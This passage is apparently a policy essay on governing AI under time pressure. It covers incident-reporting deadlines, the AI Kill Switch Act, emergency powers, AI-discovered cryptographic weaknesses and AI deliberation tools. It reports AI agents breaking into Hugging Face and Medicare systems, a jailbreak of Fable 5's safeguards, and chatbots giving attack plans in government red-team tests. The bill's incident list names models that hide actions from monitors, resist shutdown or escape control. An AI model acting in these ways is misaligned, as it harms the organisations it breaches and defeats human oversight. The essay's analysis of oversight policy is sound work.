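| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 17 August |
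| California, as its expert panel proposes | 48 hours | 14 August |

The slowest of these would have brought the news two weeks before OpenAI's email. But OpenAI probably did not have to report the breach in California. The state's law broadly covers incidents in which somebody is hurt, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The agent hurt nobody. The European code comes closer to covering the breach because it mentions cyberattacks, but OpenAI would have reported it to officials in Brussels. None of the three requires a developer to tell the organisation that its agent broke into.

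These deadlines also start when the developer discovers the incident, or decides that one has occurred. In the Medicare case, cutting California's limit from 15 days to 48 hours would have saved 13 days, while spotting the break-in as it happened would have saved up to 54. A developer that rarely checks its logs can meet any deadline because it discovers few incidents. A duty to monitor agents would therefore speed up reports more than a shorter deadline. Reports can also be delayed after they arrive, as when the Australian government took nine days to pass the Medicare report to its own leaders.

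### Who could order a shutdown

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, a power designed for trade, to restrict Anthropic's AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it find and exploit software flaws. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

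Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public notice and court review, so the department did not have to persuade anyone else. In the same month, *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) made a similar complaint about President Trump's new executive order on AI, arguing that it rests on broad discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rule-making and accountability.

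The proposals of late 2026 would give officials a power meant for AI.

| | California's recommendations | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A company refuses to contain a dangerous system | The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred |
| Who holds the power | State officials | The Secretary, through the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
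| How long an order lasts | Legislators would have to decide | No limit |
| Who reviews it | Legislators would have to decide | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| Status on 5 December | No bill yet | In a House committee |

California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations on 18 November that he had requested after AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies. The panel of four included Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. The state would license the auditors who test models and might assign them to companies, because auditors who depend on a company's goodwill are under pressure to please it. It could also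 limit the use of AI to design AI. Legislators return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that sell access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An incident counts if the system:

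- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor;
- causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage through conduct that nobody intended;
- escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary could then order the company to take steps proportionate to the danger, from suspending some accounts to shutting down completely. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Congress would receive a report on each order but would not vote on it.

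A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day after a hearing. A model that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in more than the maximum fine each day, so the fine alone might not be enough to make the largest developers comply. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and it covers systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents were taking a test and ran partly on an unreleased model. The Medicare agent also ran on an internal model. The text on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the sponsors probably wrote the bill with commercial products in mind.

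Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, which is a long wait in an emergency. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about three days. The bill's shutdown steps concern models in use and do not mention training. An order also could not reach copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in early January, because otherwise the sponsors will have to start again. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, think quick federal legislation unlikely but possible, and expect the fastest action from the states. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that the states may have a moral duty to act if Congress does not.

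Federal law could also restrict states. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers, which would probably have blocked California's 48-hour deadline. A revised outline published on 19 November would instead let states keep stricter rules.

### How long an emergency should last

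Lawyers argued about limits on emergency powers long before AI, and especially after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Bruce Ackerman of Yale proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that a president should be able to act alone for a week or two, until the legislature can meet. After that, an emergency would need a vote every two months or so, with a larger majority each time. In the American Congress, with every member voting, the numbers would be:

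| Stage | Share needed | House votes (of 435) | Senate votes (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| First renewal | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| Second renewal | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Every later renewal | 80% | 348 | 80 |

Ackerman expected that in a panic almost everyone would support the first vote. The rising threshold for later votes lets a growing minority end the emergency, so officials who know this have a reason to plan how to govern without emergency powers.

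Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue nearly the opposite in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They say courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency, because only the executive has the information, secrecy and speed to respond. They also doubt that emergency powers generally outlast the emergency.

American experience with sunset clauses is discouraging. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every later president has renewed it. Congress can end an emergency early, but the president can veto that decision, so in practice opponents need two thirds of both houses. Ackerman would instead require a large majority to continue an emergency. Satya Thallam of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports Lieu's bill, argued in the Cato Institute's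 *Clawing Back Emergency Executive Authorities* that presidents of both parties have accumulated such powers for decades and that nobody reviews them consistently.

Emergency powers without good limits can also provoke a backlash. All fifty governors used emergency powers during the pandemic, and many state legislatures then took those powers away. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Schwab (2026) calls this a shortsighted overcorrection that may be unconstitutional.

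Under the Kill Switch Act, an order would have no end date, and the official who issued it would be the first to review it. An expiry date would help, but Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each renewal, rising to 80 per cent, does not suit a dangerous AI model very well. After a terrorist attack, alarm fades and often the danger does too, whereas a model that could help someone attack a power grid in March can still do so in November. Under the 80 per cent rule, 21 senators could let a company switch the model back on against the wishes of the other 79.

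Legislators could get most of the benefit of emergency orders by making each one expire after, say, 30 days unless a court extends it, and by using that time to write a standing rule, such as a test the model must pass. Courts are better placed to review these orders than most emergency measures, because each order affects one company with good lawyers and a strong reason to appeal. The appeals court in Washington would need a deadline, though, because it paused a contempt inquiry for almost ten months with a stay meant to last days.

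The June export controls support Posner and Vermeule's view on speed, since the Commerce Department both acted and reversed itself quickly. But its order cut off far more people than intended, and Anthropic had no published standard showing what it had to fix. An executive that can act quickly may also choose not to act, as British ministers did in February 2020. Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI, and Hashim and colleagues call the administration too capricious to be relied on to prevent a catastrophe. California's proposal would partly address this problem by giving another government the power to act.

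### Emergencies before anything has happened

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for officials to use emergency powers before there is an emergency.

The Kill Switch Act appears to meet this objection because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. But the Act defines loss of control loosely. An agent that cheats on a task is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and agents do that often, so a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find an incident. Frazier's objection has more force against California's power, which would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, perhaps before anyone has been harmed. A legislature could narrow either trigger by requiring evidence of serious harm,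 or of a specific and imminent threat of it, and by making officials publish their reasons.

Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, thinks the greater danger is delay. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), she argues that AI companies' voluntary promises have failed. She cites a test in which government investigators posed as attackers. In less than 12 hours each time, four leading chatbots gave them usable plans for bombing a target and for attacking the power grid. The federal centre that tests AI models has about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the FDA spends on overseeing drugs.

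Most of what Kornbluh wants is ordinary law that works faster. Congress would give a new agency specific duties and deadlines, with default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses them. Her model is a 1984 hazardous waste law, in which Congress banned untreated waste from landfills after set dates unless the environmental regulator had issued treatment standards by then. Industry did not want a total ban, so it had a reason to help the regulator finish on time.

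This is a better answer to Frazier than a defence of emergency powers, because officials with clear rules already in place need to declare fewer emergencies. But a default rule takes effect on a date chosen years earlier, so it could not have stopped the agents in July.

Lawyers and technologists writing for the University of Florida (2026) also argue that the switch would not solve the problem its supporters worry about, and that regulators should concentrate on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. An intruder could also try to use a switch that lets officials turn off a widely used system. But the lack of a working shutdown causes problems too, as OpenAI found when its automatic one failed in September.

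*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, considers the same problem between countries. It concludes that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The financial cases offer some support. In 1933 Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in nine hours, and automatic trading halts were introduced a year after the crash of 1987.

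Crises tend to favor proposals that are already written. Roosevelt used drafts written for Hoover, and Lieu and Moran already had a bill when the Hugging Face attack became public, though it did not fit the attack. Anyone who expects a crisis to produce an agreement therefore has a strong reason to settle the details beforehand, including the limits that Frazier wants. Relying on a crisis also works only if the world can recover from the first one.

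### A request to stop looking

The New York Times reported that in early December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

Much of the internet relies on *public-key cryptography*, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as factoring a number with more than 600 digits. A faster method of solving one of them could let an attacker read messages or forge signatures. In 2024 the American standards agency published *post-quantum* standards, replacements based on other problems and meant to resist quantum computers. Many organisations have not finished switching to them.

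On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Both brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

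They did not announce a pause in research, but they restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. These steps partly meet the NSA's request for a small team. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch. Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

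The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for judging how much time there is. Let x be the number of years a secret must stay secret, y the years an organisation needs to change its systems, and z the years until attackers can break the old ones. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them later, so the last secret sent before the change remains exposed for

x + y − z

years, if that number is positive. Suppose that a hospital must protect records for ten years, needs two years to switch, and attackers will have a working method in one. The last records it sends under the old system will be exposed for 11 years. If the companies' silence keeps the method from attackers for an extra year, that falls only to 10.

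The extra year matters much more for logins and digital signatures, which an attacker has to forge while other computers still accept them. If z is two years, the hospital would finish switching just in time, and none of its logins would be exposed. So withholding the methods could protect payments and software updates almost completely, but do little for secrets someone has already recorded.

Withholding a method delays attackers until someone else finds it. Pausing research delays the discovery of further weaknesses by the two companies most likely to report them. Shafi Goldwasser, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer, makes this case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies'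 own account supports her. If two of them found weaknesses separately at about the same time, a third developer or a foreign intelligence service could do so too, and might not tell anyone.

The best argument for the NSA's request is that companies leak. Kornbluh cites a security firm whose AI agents, by its own account, needed less than 12 hours to break into Anthropic's internal business systems, and prosecutors who accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The more people study an attack, the more copies of it exist for someone to steal. But this justifies limiting who sees the results, which the companies have begun to do, rather than ending the research. The NSA also has its own interest in the request, because an agency that breaks codes can use weaknesses that few people know about.

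### Ninety days, or longer

Security researchers have long had to decide when to publish a dangerous discovery. Under *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately and sets a date for publishing the flaw, whether or not the maker has fixed it by then. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally allows 90 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports from many researchers, allows 45. The deadline puts pressure on makers who would otherwise leave their customers at risk.

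The usual deadlines of 45 and 90 days, counted from 5 December, would end on 19 January and 5 March 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI may not finish their own switch until the end of June, so the attacks could have been published while even their discoverers were exposed. No single company can fix a flaw in a widely used algorithm by sending out an update, as it could for its own product. Banks, hospitals and the makers of card readers all have to replace the algorithm themselves.

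Cryptographers have allowed more time in such cases. In February 2017 researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, told the chipmaker Infineon that its chips were generating weak keys, then waited about eight months before announcing the flaw. The chips were in some 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Estonia suspended the cards' certificates in November, as the full details came out, and had cardholders update them. The researchers had agreed on a date for disclosure, so everyone who knew about the flaw also knew how long they had.

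The companies' joint statement in December 2026 gave a date for their own switch but not for publishing the methods. Without a publication date, organisations that have delayed switching for years can delay again, and independent cryptographers cannot check whether the weaknesses are as limited as the companies believe. The statement also named no algorithms, so people had to guess which ones were affected. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance.

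The companies could keep the methods secret but let a few outside cryptographers examine them now, as Britain's agency has apparently been able to examine the finding. They could then set a publication date late enough for most banks and hospitals to finish switching, and postpone it only if those cryptographers agree.

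## AI tools that help people deliberate

Triggers, temporary orders and emergency powers save time by postponing deliberation or leaving people out of it. Some governments and researchers are trying to make deliberation itself faster, mostly with *large language models*, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These tools can let many more people take part in the same number of weeks. Whether they also shorten the process depends on which part of the work the AI does.

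### Which steps get faster

| Step | What AI can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Write and translate invitations | People have to hear about it and agree to take part |
| Informing | Summarise evidence, answer questions | People have to read and think |
| Collecting views | Interview thousands of people at once | Each of them has to find the time |
| Sorting | Group the responses by theme within hours | Officials have to check the result |
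| Drafting | Write a statement or report in seconds | Someone has to judge whether it is right |
| Discussing | Prompt quiet members | People talk no faster than before |
| Deciding | Supply forecasts and advice | Those with authority have to agree |

Suppose that sorting and drafting take up a share p of the total time, and that a tool makes them s times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

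1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole program, and the same law applies to deliberation. If sorting and drafting take half of the time and AI does them 20 times faster, the whole process is only 1.9 times faster. If the AI took no time at all, the process would be twice as fast.

The formula overstates the time saved when the tool creates new work. Greater Cambridge planners and the University of Liverpool built PlanAI, which summarises responses to plans for new development. According to *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG, 2026), a blog post from Britain's housing ministry, PlanAI cut the analysis in one trial from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, making it about 70 times faster. Five more authorities then tried it and reported gains of around 90 per cent, but some spent two to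 three weeks redacting responses, formatting data and rerunning the tool until the output was usable.

One of the five, Greenwich in London, had three months to process 3,000 comments and revise its plan. If sorting the comments by hand would have taken two weeks, a tool ten times as fast would save 1.8 weeks, but two weeks of preparation would cancel that saving. A council could keep most of the saving by settling its data format and policy names before the comments arrive.

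### Sorting tens of thousands of responses

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Analysts usually read a sample, agree on a list of themes, and mark which themes each response raises. Consult, a tool from the government's AI team, proposes the themes, lets officials edit the list, and assigns themes to every response.

In 2025 the Independent Water Commission used Consult, the UK government's AI tool, to sort more than 50,000 responses. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, followed by 22 hours of checking by experts. If 22 hours was the experts' combined time, they had less than two seconds per response and must have checked only a sample. The government hopes that Consult will eventually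 save 75,000 staff days a year, or about 125 per consultation.

According to the same announcement, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because it had two chances to agree. If a third human group had a 55 per cent chance of matching each of the others, and those chances were independent, it would match at least one of them about 80 per cent of the time.

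The *F1 score* is a fairer measure. It combines precision, the share of the tool's labels that are right, with recall, the share of the right labels that the tool found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer assigns themes A, B and C to a response and the tool assigns only A and B, precision is 1, recall is two thirds and F1 is 0.8. On the water review, Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

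In several other evaluations, reviewers started from the tool's answers, a weakness that the scores don't show. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a consultation on disability benefits in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. They saw the themes that Consult had chosen and could save them unchanged. Half of the reviews took 19 seconds or less, and the data would look the same whether a reviewer agreed with the themes or was in a hurry. The Department for Transport tested a similar tool, CAT, with and without showing reviewers the tool's answers first, and CAT's score was much higher when they started from those answers.

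| Test | Reviewers saw the AI's answer first | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| CAT, blind test | No | 0.75 |
| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

The Scottish figure comes from *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) and the last two from the Department for Transport's *AI consultation analysis tool CAT evaluation*. The two CAT tests used different questions, so the gap of 0.18 is only a rough guide to how much the order matters. However, reviewers of the disability consultation did not simply accept the suggested themes. When two of them checked the same response, they chose identical themes only 65 per cent of the time, although both had started from the same suggestion. Sorting opinions is subjective, and another person might do no better than about 0.75 in a blind test.

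The tools are worst at finding themes that nobody has specified in advance. In blind tests, CAT found about 75 per cent of the themes that human researchers had found. Missing a theme does more harm than mislabelling a response, because it loses the point of everyone who raised it, not just one person's. The Department for Transport therefore advises officials to spend their time reviewing the list of themes, and treats checking the labels afterwards as optional.

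In the disability consultation, reviewers' corrections moved a theme by an average of only half a place in the ranking of common concerns. This is reassuring if ministers want to know what worries most people. But a consultation should also find a mistake in the proposal that only one respondent has spotted, and a ranking of common concerns won't show it. CAT searches separately for rare themes, and the Water Commission's staff also read the responses of important organisations by hand.

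### A month in Bowling Green

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green, expects to grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. In February 2025 it opened a website where residents could suggest what they wanted and vote on each other's ideas. *We Asked. You answered*, the project's own report, counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes in 33 days. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, then sorted 3,940 ideas into 12 topics and summarized where people agreed.

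According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas*, the analysis took minutes and, by the project team's own estimate, saved 28 days of work. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them.

The county presented its plan on 30 April 2026, 440 days after the website opened. Without the AI tool, the process might have taken 468 days, about 6% longer. The rest of the time went to work by eight volunteer groups, which had begun meeting monthly in 2024. They read the residents' ideas, wrote recommendations and waited for a steering committee to combine them (BG 2050 Initiative, *BG2050 Strategic Plan*, 2026). Nobody needed to rush a plan for 25 years ahead, but a faster tool would not have changed how often the volunteers met.

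The website expanded participation in the initiative from about 100 local leaders to about one in ten of Bowling Green's residents. Jigsaw then ran a national conversation about freedom and equality in September 2025. *Visualizing "We the People"* (2026) describes how more than 2,400 Americans from all 435 congressional districts wrote answers in their own words and AI asked each of them follow-up questions, which a polling firm would need many interviewers to do.

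### The Habermas Machine

Summaries show where people differ but do not settle anything. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a tool to draft statements that a divided group might accept, and named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. It works as follows:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
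2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. An election among the predicted rankings picks the statements that the group will see.
5. Members rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the two models repeat the process with the criticisms included.

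The election uses the Schulze method, which compares the draft statements in pairs. Suppose two members rank three drafts A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one member ranked it first. If no draft beats all the others, the method compares the strength of chains of pairwise victories. Rankings also limit exaggeration, because members can't gain influence by overstating how strongly they dislike a draft.

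Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people. Participants rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a later review, reports that just over 56 per cent preferred the AI's version. Groups were less divided after the discussion than before it. Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the British population and found the same pattern.

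The machine did only modestly better than the human mediators, who were people playing the role for the study, so the result does not show that it would beat a professional. It also saves only a modest amount of time. The machine drafts a statement in seconds and a person needs several minutes, but each question still took about 15 minutes because participants had to read, write and rank. If a human mediator spent five minutes on each of two statements, the discussion would take 25 minutes, so the machine makes it about 1.7 times as fast.

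Some critics object to the goal. Volpe, whose work the 2026 review discusses, argues that maximising agreement may conflict with what Habermas meant by deliberation, in which people form their views freely by exchanging reasons. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of voting rule, training data and target each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life. Participants in the experiment never spoke to each other, which may have made them more honest but gave them little opportunity to build trust.

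A more practical limit is that the machine finds common ground among people who already know the subject. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine gives participants no information. In mid-March 2020, five well-meaning advisers with case figures a week out of date could all have endorsed a statement that was wrong about the epidemic.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, worry that a statement for thousands of people would be short and bland, and that participants could not check whether it reflected what they had written. They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would split into 100 tables of ten, and the AI would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Each resident could check three statements, one for each layer.

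The layers might filter out minority views, however. A view held by a tenth of the residents would have about one supporter at each table, so it could lose at all 100 and be left out of the final statement. The original system tended to give minorities extra weight after the round of criticism, which would help, but nobody has yet shown that this still happens with three layers.

### Prompting people to speak

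A facilitator can also help a meeting use what its members already know. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025) compared 281 groups that had to share facts before making a decision. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the groups with an AI facilitator, 47 per cent of those with a human facilitator and 39 per cent of those with none. The AI addressed a member directly in 68 per cent of its messages and the human facilitators did so in 25 per cent of theirs, so much of the difference may come from calling on people by name, which a human chair can learn to do.

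Such a prompt could have helped Trans Union's directors in 1980, when nobody asked the finance chief to explain his view of the price. But a group also has to use the facts its members share. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups tried to choose the best candidate. Facilitating the whole group brought out the most information about the right candidate. Facilitating individual members brought out less, but those groups were better at turning what they knew into the right choice.

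These experiments provide little evidence about whether AI speeds up group decisions. Every group in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) had five minutes to divide money among charities, so the study could not measure whether AI helped groups agree sooner. AI facilitators may even waste time. The language models in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) were much more likely than people to intervene in online discussions, and in 36 cases no human judge agreed with the choice most of the models made.

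### A slate that everyone can find themselves in

A single statement for a whole population leaves some people out. *Generative social choice* is a method for writing several statements that together represent a group fairly. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) used it to reduce the written opinions of 100 people to five statements.

A language model predicts how strongly each person would agree with any statement, and writes the statement that a given set of people would support most. With 100 people and five statements, each statement has to represent 20 people. The procedure looks for the statement with the highest level of agreement from its 20th-strongest supporter, assigns it to its 20 strongest supporters, and repeats the search among the remaining people.

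The procedure provably satisfies a guarantee called *balanced justified representation*. If 20 or more people would all give the same statement a score of at least 4 out of 5, at least one of them gets a statement that he or she scores at 4 or more. This holds because all of the group's members are still available at the start of the first round that removes any of them, so that statement has at least 20 supporters at 4 or above. The procedure chooses a statement at least as good by that measure, so everyone it removes in that round, including the group's member, scores the chosen statement at 4 or more.

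The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not just those on a list. But it ensures only that one member of the group is satisfied, and it does not cover a group of 19 at all. It also assumes that the model predicts people's scores correctly, which a proof cannot establish. A successor with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), allows statements of different lengths and explains why balance matters. If 80 people favour a proposal and 20 oppose it, one statement for each side would make the two views look equally common. A balanced slate of five would have four statements for the supporters and one for the opponents.

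### Stand-ins at machine speed

All these methods still need people to take part. A more radical idea is to let AI agents deliberate for them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan et al., 2025) argues that institutions diverge from what people value partly because democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while technology moves on.

Proponents of *thick models of value* think AI systems need better records of what people care about. A list of choices doesn't show whether someone scrolls through social media for hours out of habit or because they value it. A thick model records the reasons behind a value and how it relates to the person's other values, so that an AI agent could apply it to questions the person has never considered. Proponents hope this will lead to, among other things, "democratic agents" that negotiate limits on infrastructure in real time. They acknowledge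 that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

On Habermolt, a public website, an AI agent interviews its user, stores a written profile, and then joins debates at regular intervals while the user is away. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) covers 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Opinions within a debate were more alike when agents wrote them from the stored profile (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means practically the same) than when agents wrote them after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase.

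The topic interviews included only 33 opinions. But longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran themselves, probably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the models' own default views on a subject. If so, a thousand agents may add little to what one model would have produced.

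Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 people whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever changed one. They were in a similar position to the Patriot crews, who could override the system but seldom had reason to check it. The other 83 users may have been content, though most probably never read what their agents had written.

Reaching agreement also meant giving up detail. Low and colleagues had two AI judges rate the winning statements from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The site's own method averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but one of the judges found that agents were then much less likely to see the result as theirs. A government in an emergency has to say who will do what by when, and the agents standing in for people found it hardest to agree on those details.

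### Legitimacy, fake participants and one adviser for everyone

In a 2024 survey by Britain's statistics office, only 30 per cent of adults said they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks. Councils using PlanAI can let people opt out, and officials then read their responses by hand. About 5 per cent opted out in Greater Cambridge's latest consultation. The option is sensible, but it would take much more staff time if half the public chose it.

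Poggiali (2025), in *Solidarity, Not Speed, for AI Governance*, argues that governments use speed to escape accountability, and that "strategic slowness" protects consultation and inclusion. She is writing about decisions that can wait, and slowness protects nobody if the decision no longer matters by the time consultation ends. But her warning does apply to a minister who uses a summary produced in two hours as a reason to shorten the month people have to respond.

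AI also makes it easy to fake public comments. Planning Magazine quotes a warning that the more AI-written comments people submit, the less credible all comments become. Anyone with a chatbot could produce as many comments as Greenwich received, and a tool that counts themes would then rank the invented concern higher. As with AI-drafted court filings, the comments now take less work to write than to check. Generative social choice is open to the same attack, since 20 fake accounts among 100 participants are enough to claim one of the five statements. Organisers would have to verify that every participant is a real person, and a summary tool cannot shorten that work.

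Even honest advice can mislead a group if everyone gets it from the same source. Suppose five advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right about 84 per cent of the time if they reach their views independently, but only 70 per cent if all five repeat the same model's answer. Their unanimity also makes that answer look more certain than it is. American commanders faced this problem in 1979, when three command centres showed the same false attack because they all displayed the same data.

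### How good is the advice?

AI models can disagree widely when they judge the same text. In the Habermolt study, two AI judges compared a statement from a model told to be specific with one written without that instruction, and decided which better represented each agent. Among cases where a judge gave the same verdict regardless of the order of the statements, one judge preferred the specific statement 26 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent. An official who consulted only one judge would not have known that the answer was in doubt.

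A more powerful model does not necessarily judge better. The model that predicts members' rankings in the Habermas Machine was small and dated, but Tessler and colleagues report that it outperformed a large general-purpose model, mainly because it had been trained on people's actual rankings. In a new kind of emergency, nobody will have collected such data beforehand.

Emergency decisions also need more than prediction. In February 2020 British ministers had to judge how likely the scientists' worst case was, and a good forecaster, human or machine, might have helped them. But a forecast could only inform the decision to close schools, not settle it, because that was a choice between harms. When language models were put in charge of countries in simulated crises, they escalated unpredictably, which is a reason not to leave such choices to them.

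### Untested in an emergency

Researchers and officials have tested Consult, CAT, PlanAI, Sensemaker, the Habermas Machine and Habermolt on questions that could wait. The shortest government deadline among these trials was three months, in Greenwich. None of the trials shows how a tool would perform when the facts change daily, participants are frightened and officials have no time to rerun a bad summary.

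The speed-up formula can be used to estimate how much such a tool might help. Suppose consulting a citizens' panel takes 30 days: 14 to recruit it, 2 to inform its members, 5 to collect their views, 6 to sort and draft, 2 to discuss and 1 to decide. AI that sorts and drafts 20 times faster would cut the total to about 24 days. Recruiting the panel in advance would cut it to 16 without any AI, and doing both would cut it to just over 10.

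In October 2020, 18 days passed between the advice for further restrictions in Wales and the start of its firebreak lockdown, which would have left time for a ten-day process, but American regulators had only a weekend to deal with Silicon Valley Bank. A government could test a standing panel and a sorting tool in a rehearsal such as Exercise Pegasus, using invented case numbers that change overnight, and count how many mistakes officials catch before they have to decide.
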